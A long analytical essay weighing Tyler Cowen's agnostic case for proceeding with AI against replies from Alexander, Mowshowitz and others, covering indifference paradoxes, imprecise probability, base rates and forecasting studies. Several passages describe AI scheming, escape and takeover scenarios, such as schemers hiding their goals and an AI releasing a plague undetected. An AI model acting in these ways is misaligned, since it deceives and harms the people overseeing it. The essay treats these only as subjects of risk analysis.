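Alexander inserts "Therefore, it'll be fine" in place of a paragraph in Cowen's Marginal Revolution post that recommends radical agnosticism and endorses constructive work on alignment. He then moves directly from Cowen's remark that the risk "should not impress you very much" to "So we should take the plunge", skipping five paragraphs that contain the objection about the plane, Cowen's answer to it, the benefits of AI and the competition with China. Anyone who knew the post only from Alexander's quotations would think that Cowen's case for taking the plunge rested on ignorance alone.

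Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution on 30 March that the restatement was "simply not what I wrote". He complained that Alexander used a narrow conception of rationalism and did not engage with historical reasoning. He also accused Alexander of overlooking the negative bias in long discussions of the topic, and the point that people cannot do more for safety until they have seen more of the technology. Aschenbrenner reported in a footnote that Cowen thought Alexander and Mowshowitz had failed to apply historical analysis or to address the China argument. Alexander noted in an Astral Codex Ten open thread that part of the dispute was whether he had misunderstood Cowen.

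Cowen was right that Alexander's post never mentions China, and half right about its treatment of history. Alexander quotes the passages about printing and fire, but he spends only a few sentences on what past inventions might show about extinction. In Alexander's defence, he set out to attack an inference about risk, and competition with China has no bearing on whether that inference is valid.

Aschenbrenner's story about COVID-19 helps to separate the two issues. As he remembers it, the German health minister said around 8 March 2020 that there was no need to do anything because the virus was nothing to worry about. Two days later, the minister said there was no need to do anything because it was inevitable. Alexander's charge would be a good answer to an official who called a virus harmless because nobody had studied it, but not to one who called it unstoppable, who might be wrong for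 quite different reasons.

The charge holds against conclusion A, that high estimates of existential risk should not move us, as most readers will understand it. Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility, mainly because no one can foresee such futures. Alexander asks whether "distant" means his own estimate of 33%, the 5–10% that he cites as the median AI researcher's answer in a survey, or 1%. He suspects that Cowen chose the word to suggest a risk too small to worry about without giving a number he would have to defend. The criticism is fair, because someone who had no idea how likely extinction was could not know that it was a distant possibility.

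The charge does not address the narrower version of A, that the pessimists' estimates are poor evidence because arguing at length tends to make people pessimistic. Alexander quotes Cowen's description of this tendency but does not discuss whether it exists.

The charge mostly does not apply to Conclusion B, that we should take the plunge. A person can believe that AI is coming anyway, that it will bring benefits and that Americans would lose by waiting, without believing that things will be fine. The Free Press reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. In her introduction, the editor took the essay's main point to be that people cannot and will not stop the technology. She then said that nobody knew whether Geoffrey Hinton's fears were justified, so she had evidently not read the essay as a promise of safety.

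Even so, Cowen lists the benefits of going ahead without weighing any chance of catastrophe against them. He may have left it out because he thought waiting would not reduce it, in which case the charge does not affect B. But if he left it out because he thought it too distant to count, he was relying on A, and Alexander's objection applies to B too.

Some of Cowen's readers found an argument that Alexander's three attempts had missed. One, commenting on the LessWrong post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, took Cowen to mean that our civilisation has prospered by being optimistic in the face of Knightian uncertainty and letting people act on their own judgment, and that we should keep doing what worked. This argument relies on the policy's past success, so it doesn't require a forecast that AI will be safe. Its weakness is assuming that what worked for printing and fossil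 fuels will also work for a technology whose failure might leave nobody to correct the mistake.

Opponents of regulation also argue from uncertainty without claiming that AI is safe. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Mowshowitz responds to the argument that comprehensive AI regulation is a bad idea because AI's future is uncertain. He accepts this argument against rules for particular uses, since officials cannot know in advance which uses will matter. But he thinks uncertainty is itself something to guard against, so it is no reason to avoid precautions against the technology as a whole getting out of control.

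### Whether Cowen can be both agnostic and optimistic

Cowen forecasts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, then claims a few paragraphs later that no one is good at predicting such outcomes. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because his forecast is such a prediction.

A defender could say that Cowen can expect a major technology to do more good than harm without knowing what it will do. Similarly, someone who buys shares in every company on the stock market doesn't know which will prosper but can reasonably expect the market as a whole to rise, as it has over most long periods. This defence is coherent, but it lets people forecast an overall result without knowing any of the details. Whether humanity survives is also an overall result, so a pessimist may say, "I can't tell you how it will happen, but I expect it to end badly." Cowen could reply that the historical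 record supports his forecast better than the pessimist's, but he would then be comparing evidence with the pessimists, which is close to the "arguing back" he had advised against.

Cowen could also think a good outcome is likely without thinking the risk is small. Alexander thinks AI probably won't cause human extinction, but he puts the chance at 33%. Aschenbrenner agrees with Cowen that the good will probably outweigh the bad considerably, but still finds a 5% chance of catastrophe frightening. Similarly, a patient may expect an operation to do more good than harm and still want to know why one patient in twenty dies of it. On this reading, Cowen's two statements are compatible, but his optimism doesn't support A.

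Optimism about AI is not a reason to take fewer precautions if it depends on people taking them. In another footnote, Aschenbrenner says that expecting a good outcome is a weak reply to any particular policy on AI. He is optimistic because he thinks people can deal with the challenge competently if they make the effort, and he does not think they can ignore it. Cowen's support for alignment research suggests that he may hold a similar view.

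A commenter under Mowshowitz's reply, *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, accused Cowen of using ignorance about a technology's long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about its immediate ones. Engineers can warn that a particular nuclear plant design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over a century. Cowen accepts that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly, so his agnosticism gives him no reason to ignore an engineer's warning about a system that a company is about to switch on.

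## What probability, if any, ignorance supports

In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replaced Cowen's "distant possibility" with the rule that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example was "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of nonsense words. Anyone who gives a different figure can't justify it by uncertainty alone and has to present a case. If the rule applied to AI, complete ignorance would be terrifying, because it would put the probability of human extinction at 50%.

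### How the answer depends on the list

Alexander's rule applies the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favors one over another. The principle works well for dice. Keynes, who named it in 1921, also gave a standard example of what is wrong with it, which Norton (2008) retells in *Ignorance and Indifference*. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody knows which, so each gets a probability of one third. But someone who asks whether he comes from France or the British Isles, which consist of Ireland and Great Britain, will give France one half, despite having no new evidence about the man.

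If every possibility gets equal probability, the probability of extinction from AI also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "extinction" and "no extinction", extinction gets 50%. If they are extinction, permanent tyranny, a world much like today's and a far better one, it gets 25%. If extinction is one of a hundred scenarios, it gets 1%. A pessimist can raise the figure by splitting extinction into an engineered virus, a war started by machines, a slow loss of farmland to data centres and so on. If sixty of a hundred scenarios end in extinction, the figure is 60%.

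Cowen can't infer a small risk of extinction from the claim that "all the possibilities are distant", because every scenario looks distant when described in enough detail, including those in which things go well. Alexander made this objection when he argued that a hundred stories about an alien starship need not be equally specific or equally likely. But the same is true of "AI causes extinction" and "AI does not cause extinction", which Alexander's own rule treats as equally specific and equally likely.

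Assigning 50% to every claim we know nothing about is also inconsistent. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of an object of unknown colour. The object is either red or not, so red gets 50%, and by the same reasoning so do black and blue. These probabilities add up to 150%, though the object can have only one colour. Giving 50% each to extinction, permanent tyranny and a golden age would be inconsistent in the same way.

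Alexander has a partial defence. A reader of the bloxors question doesn't know what the words mean, so can't tell whether being greeblic is rare or what it would exclude, whereas everyone knows what extinction means and what it excludes. Alexander also doesn't use 50% for AI. His own figure is 33%, which he reached after a lot of thought. But his demand that Cowen argue for a figure applies equally to anyone who says 50%.

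Some pessimists also count possibilities. Mowshowitz, in his reply to Cowen, said that a true agnostic should consider the possible arrangements of matter, or the possible minds, and notice that nearly all of them contain nothing people value. This would make a bad outcome the natural expectation if the future were drawn at random from those possibilities. But developers train AI systems on human writing and select the ones that behave as they want, and people disagree about how well that selection works.

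*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a more technical argument of this sort, about "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims until they can escape control. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, while an honest system must have benign ones, so there seem to be many more possible schemers than honest systems. Belrose and Pope reply that the same counting would show that neural networks always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, when in practice they often do well on new ones.

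A defender of the counting argument could say that someone who had never seen a neural network trained should have taken seriously the possibility that it would just memorise its training data, and that nobody has yet seen the AI systems the argument is about. This limited point seems right to me.

 

*counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum essay, similarly argues that not knowing what goals an AI will develop is a reason to be uncertain about them, but a poor reason to think doom is highly probable.

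### Attempts to rescue the principle

Requiring the finest possible division of outcomes solves this problem for a die, because its six faces can't be divided further. The requirement rules out the list "2 or not 2" and leaves the six faces. It can't be applied to descriptions of the future, because anyone can split a scenario again by adding a detail.

Quantities that vary continuously have no smallest unit either. In the late 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. He asked how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle. Picking the chord's two end points at random gives an answer of one third. Picking a point at random along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives one half. Picking the chord's midpoint at random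 from the whole area of the circle gives one quarter. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with its version of the principle. *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that short lists of possibilities have the same problem, because their items may not be the right ones to treat equally.

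The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that symmetry could pick out the right probabilities. *what makes a probability question well defined part ii* explains his idea with a die. Swapping the labels on two faces leaves the problem unchanged, so the two faces must have the same probability. Swapping "2" with "not 2" changes the problem, so this reasoning doesn't make those two equally probable. For Bertrand's chord problem, Jaynes argued that the answer should not depend on the circle's size or position, because the question doesn't mention them, and he arrived at one half. Whether or not that settles Bertrand's problem, symmetry doesn't help much with AI, because "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out" are not interchangeable labels, and people know a great deal about how the two differ.

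Norton gives an example in which spreading probability evenly leads to conflicting answers, even though the situation is perfectly symmetric. A glass holds water and wine, with at most twice as much of one as of the other. Spreading probability evenly over the ratio of water to wine, from one half to two, gives a two-thirds chance that there is more water than wine. Doing the same with the ratio of wine to water, which is an equally natural choice, gives a two-thirds chance that there is more wine.

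The most careful modern defence, Pettigrew's *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, argues instead from the aim of having accurate beliefs. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way, and every other forecast has a larger maximum penalty. A person with no evidence who wants above all to avoid being badly wrong should therefore give every possibility the same probability.

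This is a real argument for spreading probability evenly, but it applies only once someone has fixed the list of outcomes. With four outcomes instead of two, the same caution leads to 25% each. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, also pointed out that a person who follows Pettigrew's version can't learn from experience. Three tosses of an unfamiliar coin can come out in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, then after two heads the two remaining sequences, heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails, are still equally likely, so the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50%. The same would be true after a thousand heads in a row. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, treats the even spread as rationally permitted but no longer required.

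Norton concludes that no probability can represent complete ignorance. He thinks the principle of indifference is nearly a platitude and that the paradoxes come from forcing it into numbers that must add up to one. In his state of complete ignorance, a person believes "France" and "France or Ireland" to the same degree, which probabilities can match only if Ireland's is zero. Zero can't represent ignorance either, because the outcomes can't all have zero probability, and under the usual rules no later evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* keeps more of the principle by stating it as comparisons of confidence, without numbers. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, complains that people who adopt such principles are normally confusing risk with uncertainty, which Knight distinguished.

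If Norton is right, anyone who applies the principle of indifference to AI and gets 50%, or 1%, is claiming to know which list of possible futures should get equal probabilities.

### Two records to choose from

People who lack a theory often use a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in a set of similar cases, called the reference class. Alexander offered two reference classes for AI. Since the start of agriculture there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions and none killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times, by his count, one species of human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the new species wiped out the old one, which suggests about 100%. He used these figures, without defending either, to describe what LessWrong users call "reference class tennis", in which people keep answering each other's base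 rates with new ones.

Even taken at face value, neither record justifies certainty. Laplace had a formula for a run of similar cases: add one to the number of times the event has happened, add two to the number of cases, and divide. A hundred harmless inventions then give the next one a 1 in 102 chance of killing everybody, or about 1%. Twelve replacements out of twelve give 13 in 14, or about 93%. (The formula lets people learn from experience because it spreads probability evenly over the possible frequencies, where the coin example spread it over the possible sequences. That is one more choice of list.)

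Both records also have faults. The fact that no invention has killed humanity is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to count one that had. Australopithecines, unlike people building AI, did not design their successors or influence what those successors would want. Some hominid species probably evolved gradually into the next one instead of being outcompeted by it, and many people living today carry Neanderthal DNA.

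The best reason for choosing one reference class over another would be that its members share with AI whatever produced their outcomes. Printing presses and steam engines had no aims of their own. They did nothing unless somebody ran them, and when they did harm, people had time to notice and make changes. The later hominids had aims, multiplied without outside control, and competed with their neighbours for land and food. The weight a person gives each class should therefore depend on how likely they think it is that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, as the hominids did, rather than remain a tool.

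That makes base rates much less useful to Cowen than they first appear. He wanted to use history to avoid long arguments about what future AI systems will be like. But anyone who chooses the history of inventions over the history of hominids has already taken a side in those arguments.

### Averaging over rival views

A person who can't choose doesn't have to. Suppose a reader finds an argument for AI risk fairly impressive but probably wrong, and gives it a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, the risk of an existential catastrophe is 50%. The reader gives the other 80% to a more comfortable view on which the risk is 0.1%. The overall risk is

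0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.1008,

or about 10%. Nearly all of it comes from the argument that the reader thinks is probably wrong.

Doubt of this kind pulls estimates away from both extremes, so citing it only against pessimists leaves out its effect on very low estimates. Someone whose analysis implies a risk of 0.1%, but who admits a 5% chance that the analysis is mistaken and the risk is then 20%, should put the overall risk at about 1.1%, eleven times the original figure. A pessimist who is at 99%, but gives a 20% chance to a view that implies only 1%, should come down to about 79%.

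If each claim in the nine-part argument Cowen jokes about has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are true is about 13%. Long arguments therefore deserve suspicion, but 13% isn't a distant possibility, and the risk wouldn't be zero just because one of the claims was false.

The 20% weight is the obvious weakness, and Cowen's point that long discussion makes people gloomier is a reason to lower it. A weight of 2% lowers the overall risk to about 1.1%. To get below 1%, the reader would have to give the argument less than a 1.8% chance of being right. A figure that low may be correct, but someone who claims to know nothing about the subject can't make such a confident judgment about a disputed argument. A pessimist also can't raise the total indefinitely by inventing more arguments, because the weights must add up to one and each new argument takes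 its share from the others.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Suppose the reader can't defend 20% or any other single weight, and can say only that the argument has between a 0% and an 80% chance of being right. The same calculation then gives a risk between 0.1% and 40%. A belief represented by a range like this is called an imprecise probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests imagining a committee in one person's head. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and all the members are compatible with the evidence. One puts the risk at 0.1%, another at 7%, another at 40%. The person believes only what the whole committee accepts, for instance that extinction is less likely than heads on a fair coin. The members disagree about whether extinction is more likely than rolling a six, so the person has no view on that. The range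 of their probabilities isn't a margin of error around 20%, and it doesn't mean that the middle is more likely than the ends.

Some philosophers prefer a range of probabilities to a single number, partly because a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. James Joyce compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin nobody has ever tossed. Someone using single numbers would give both coins a 50% chance of heads, despite having good evidence about the first and none about the second. Defenders of single numbers reply that the two estimates respond differently to new evidence, since one more head will hardly change the first but will change the second a good deal. That is true, but it doesn't explain why somebody might reasonably prefer to bet on the first coin before seeing any more tosses.

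Adam Elga, who argues against using ranges of probabilities, gives an example in which any exact probability seems made up. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and we have to say how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Keynes had already denied in 1921 that every argument has a numerical probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, so his later statement "We simply do not know" reflected a view he had long held.

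### Whether a wide range can ever narrow

Critics object that people who hold ranges of probabilities learn badly. One complaint is about dilation, in which new information makes a range wider. In an example adapted from Roger White, somebody who knows the future writes "AI will cause extinction" on one side of a fair coin and "AI will not cause extinction" on the other, with the true sentence on heads, and paints over the marks that show which side is which. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. Suppose the coin lands with "AI will cause extinction" facing up. It has then landed heads if and only if that sentence is true, so a person whose range for extinction is 0.1% to 40% must now have the same range for heads. If the other sentence had come up, the range for heads would have been 60% to 99.9%. Either way, seeing the coin replaces an exact probability with a wide range.

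The committee analogy explains this strange result. Every member began at 50% and learned something from the coin, but they disagree about what they learned because they disagree about AI. A person with an exact estimate of 10% for extinction would also move from 50% to 10%, and nobody would find that odd. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that new evidence can also lead to a loss of opinions under a much wider class of theories than imprecise probability.

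Inertia is the more serious complaint. The natural way to represent knowing nothing is a range of 0% to 100%. Committee members at 0% and 100% stay there whatever the evidence. The members in between shift, but some always start close enough to each end to fill the gaps. The range therefore remains 0% to 100% after any amount of evidence that doesn't settle the question outright.

Evidence does shift less extreme ranges. Suppose the range is again 0.1% to 40%, and researchers run a test whose result is ten times as likely if advanced AI is safe as if it isn't. The range falls to about 0.01% to 6%. If the result is instead ten times as likely if AI is dangerous, the range becomes roughly 1% to 87%, which is wider than before. Four independent results of that strength would move the original range to between 91% and nearly 100%.

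The statistician Peter Walley accepted that a model of complete ignorance should be expected to produce inertia, and recommended starting from slightly less than complete ignorance. Susanna Rinard argues that the completely open range is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would change the rule for learning so that it discards probability functions whose forecasts turn out very badly. These replies avoid inertia, but the main attraction of ranges was that they reflected only the evidence, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out the worry that every escape from inertia brings in something else. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia is a general problem for the approach. The philosopher Seamus Bradley still thinks that some imprecise models do better overall than exact probabilities, judged both on learning and on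 not being swayed by how a problem is described.

Inertia is also a problem for anyone who takes "radical agnosticism" about AI literally. Someone who starts with the fully open range could watch twenty years of successful alignment research, or of AI systems escaping from their developers, without narrowing it. Cowen doesn't hold that view, since he says people can do more for safety once they have seen more of the technology.

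### Whether bets reveal a number anyway

Many Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with exact probabilities, reply that people have such probabilities whether they admit it or not. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to betting. Somebody offered a ticket that pays $100 if the stranger's next object is toothpaste should have a price at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell it. If that price is $30, their probability is 30%.

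Somebody with a range of 10% to 70% has no such price. This person will buy the ticket for less than $10, sell it for more than $70, and do neither in between. If pressed for a single price, most people will eventually name one. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replied that someone forced to name 0.8 need not have a reason to choose that number, and he called the demand "false precision".

Elga thought that refusing bets in this way could be plainly foolish. In a version of his example, one bet loses $10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. A person with the fully open range may decline the first bet and then the second, and so miss that gain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers found a rule for choosing with ranges that forbids declining both, and Elga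 acknowledged this in a correction to his paper.

The Bayesians are right that nobody can avoid acting. If a government that would halt AI development at a 5% risk of extinction allows it to continue, it is acting as if the risk were lower than 5%. But that choice gives the government no evidence that the risk really is that low.

A person who knows nothing relevant about AI has no basis for saying that the risk is near zero or that it is high. They may hold a range that includes both 0.1% and 40%, or choose a single figure within it, as long as nobody mistakes that figure for a finding. Claiming "less than one in a thousand" or "more than nine in ten" requires some knowledge of how AI systems behave, how people have coped with dangerous technologies, or how well anyone forecasts such things.

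## Whether the long-run course of AI can be foreseen

Cowen's first step is that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He supports it with examples from history and a passing mention of Hayek and Popper. Both had detailed theories of what people can and cannot predict, and both accepted that some forecasts are possible. The pessimists' forecast may be one of these, because they claim to know very little about the future beyond its final outcome.

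### What Popper and Hayek ruled out

Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out Popper's argument from the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The second premise is plausible because predicting a discovery in full detail would amount to making it. A doctor in 1850 who could say exactly how to make penicillin and what it would cure would already have discovered it.

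Popper was arguing against Marxists and others who believed they had found laws of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished prophecies ("Y will happen") from conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither. He also warned against mistaking a trend for a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. But he accepted that his argument didn't rule out every social prediction. An economist can still predict that a ceiling on rents will cause a shortage of flats.

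Popper's argument permits conditional predictions, and the pessimists' main claim can take this form, as in the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But unlike predictions about rent ceilings, which economists have observed many times, this one has no tested law behind it, because nobody has observed an AI far more capable than people. Popper's argument is also a problem for optimists about alignment, who can't count on researchers discovering the methods they need in time.

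Popper is an odd person to cite in support of going ahead with AI despite the uncertainty. He argued that because people can't foresee the consequences of their actions, they should reform society one piece at a time, so that they can notice and correct unintended harm.

Hayek was more interested in the present than in future discoveries. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he argued that no observer can collect the scattered knowledge on which a market depends, so economists can make only "pattern predictions" about the general features of what will happen. Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025) gives the example of a tin shortage. Users of tin will try to use less and other producers will try to make more, but nobody knows beforehand which of them will find it easiest. Hayek stressed that such predictions can be false, so they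 still contain information about the world.

Someone who says "people will lose control of machines much cleverer than they are, though I can't say how" is making a pattern prediction. Cowen can't reject it on Hayek's authority just because it lacks detail. One of Hayek's own examples helps the pessimists. He said that nobody can scientifically predict who will win a ball game between players "of approximately equal skill", because the result depends on the state of their hearts, lungs and attention at every moment. This is true only because the players are about equally skilled. If a club player faces the Wimbledon champion, any spectator can predict the winner without knowing either player's physical or mental state.

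But pattern predictions are only as good as the theory behind them. Hayek could predict how people would respond to a tin shortage because he understood why buyers and sellers react to prices. Scheall argues in *Lesser degrees of explanation* that Hayek's account of complex sciences implies a problem with their theories as well as their data. The pessimists' prediction has the same problem because it depends on a theory of what very capable AI systems will try to do.

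### Mowshowitz's prediction without a path

Mowshowitz replies to Cowen mostly by arguing that people can predict broad patterns even when they can't predict the details. He starts with Cowen's example of fire. The first people to use fire could not have foreseen steel or central heating, but he thinks someone could have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, spread over the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. In the myth of Prometheus, as he learned it, the Greek gods forbade giving people fire because it would let people displace the gods. He adds that someone early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that the industrial powers would dominate everyone else.

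Mowshowitz wrote these predictions after learning what happened, which makes them less impressive. In 1798 Thomas Malthus also made a pattern prediction. He said that population growth would keep pushing most people back into poverty, but this soon proved false in the industrial countries.

Mowshowitz asks us to suppose that developers build something more intelligent than people, which also works faster and can copy itself. Someone will eventually give some version of it a goal, and in March 2023 programmers were already turning GPT models into agents that pursue tasks on their own. Whatever the goal is, the most reliable way to achieve it will usually be to take control of the future, so a system that can take control will do so. What people value will then survive only if it happens to suit the system's goal. He thinks the Earth suits people as well as it does because human intelligence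 has shaped it without a rival.

This argument doesn't require the AI to improve itself or to use any particular weapon. Mowshowitz takes some narrower scenarios seriously, including one where an AI wins before anyone knows there is a contest, but he says his worry doesn't depend on them. The long, technical arguments that Cowen mocks come later, when people propose ways to keep control and others explain why those ways might fail. Mowshowitz doesn't claim certainty and says his estimate is below 99%.

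He is right that an outcome can be much more likely than any particular route to it. Suppose there are ten independent ways for people to lose control of AI, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is about 40%. Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely would then be true, but it wouldn't show that the overall risk is low.

The ways of losing control are not independent, though, because nearly all of them require an AI that pursues something its developers did not intend. If there is only a 20% chance that developers will build such an AI, the combined probability of these scenarios can't exceed 20%, no matter how many there are.

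The argument also makes more assumptions than Mowshowitz suggests. It assumes that developers will build systems far more capable than people, that the systems will pursue goals over long periods, that these goals will conflict with human interests, and that people will fail to correct the problem in time. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. If each has a 50% chance, the combined chance is about 6%, close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5%. Four assumptions are easier to defend than Cowen's nine, but they don't make disaster the obvious result.

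### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue along similar lines in their 2025 book but with much more confidence. They divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". In passages that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they point out that anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will be in ten minutes. They consider it an easy call that a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than every person at almost every mental task, could defeat humanity, but a hard call how it would do so.

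They expect a conflict because of how companies make AI systems. Engineers use an automatic process to adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers. The authors compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food and eventually produced people who love ice cream. Nobody studying those ancestors would have predicted ice cream. The authors expect that training an AI to be helpful will likewise give it aims that its developers neither wanted nor foresaw.

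They admit that easy predictions can fail. Their example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke up in the air in 1972.

But the lottery and the ice cube are easy to predict because people understand them well. The rules of a lottery fix the odds, and physicists have tested the laws of heat for two centuries. Quirk agrees that AI will eventually surpass people and that a superintelligence could defeat them, but he is less convinced that it would certainly choose to. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book with such a title should be full of evidence for its claim but isn't. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

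*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gives the most detailed objections. Kraus doubts that alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares say, because AI developers can pause training, test the results and make changes, which no engineer could do with evolution. They might also use AI systems to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to be useful and still safe enough to use.

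He also doubts that a hostile superintelligence would necessarily win. Companies could tighten their security and use cheaper AI models to watch the more capable ones, and by then there might be billions of other AI agents, not all of them on its side. Finally, he thinks the authors underestimate how much people would do beforehand. In the book's story, an AI called Sable starts a plague that lasts years, and nobody ever suspects an AI. Kraus thinks job losses, scams and accidents would alarm people long before then.

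The book's answer is that safety methods can be tested only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. This is a serious problem if AI abilities jump suddenly. If they grow gradually, developers can learn from each system how to manage the next one, and Kraus sees no clear reason in the book to expect a sudden jump.

These objections show why extinction is harder to predict than the melting of an ice cube. The ice melts whatever path its molecules take, and nobody is trying to stop it. With AI, much of what happens along the way would be people trying to keep control, which could change the outcome.

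Mowshowitz's argument and the book's also involve counting possible goals or futures, and the share that is bad depends on how someone divides them. segyges adds in *Counting Arguments and AI* that such reasoning would also prove that a phone's autocorrect can't work, since nearly all the words it could suggest are wrong. Autocorrect works because it doesn't choose words at random.

### Whether long argument breeds pessimism

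Cowen's third step was that people who argue at length about the future become gloomier, whatever the truth. He called the result "an illusion of predictability" in his post on Marginal Revolution. Mowshowitz replied that he could hardly remember anyone arguing that doom is likely because destruction is easy. People like him worry that it is easier for somebody to build a dangerous system than for everybody else to prevent it. But Cowen was describing a bias that people may not notice in themselves, so Mowshowitz's denial is only weak evidence against it.

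*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment on professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would also suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The added detail made the story more believable, and a reader of a detailed story about an AI takeover could make the same mistake.

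But details can also make people too optimistic. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took about 56, apparently because they pictured the work going to plan and ignored how earlier projects had gone. This suggests that long discussion of AI would make people gloomy about it if they mostly discuss disasters, and hopeful if they mostly discuss cures for cancer.

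In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics argue for about two months. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

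Two months of argument hardly changed the sceptics' views and made the worried group slightly less worried. That counts against a general tendency for argument to make people pessimistic. But the participants already had firm opinions, and the worried ones had often spent years on the subject. The experiment can't show whether those years had made them pessimistic or whether pessimists are more likely to spend years on the subject.

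The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing some very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how quickly things would happen.

### What forecasters have got right and wrong

The institute's largest study of these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast alone, then argued in teams, then compared their team's answers with another team's. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so for long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's answers.

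The results appeared in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues. These were the median estimates for the year 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

For the AI questions, the experts are those who specialised in AI. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups together.

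The low figures came from the people with the best records, which seems to support Cowen, but the superforecasters had earned those records mostly on questions about events less than a couple of years away. Some participants also had a low opinion of the discussion. One recalled that only about a third of his group took part, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world.

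In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's questions that had come due. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

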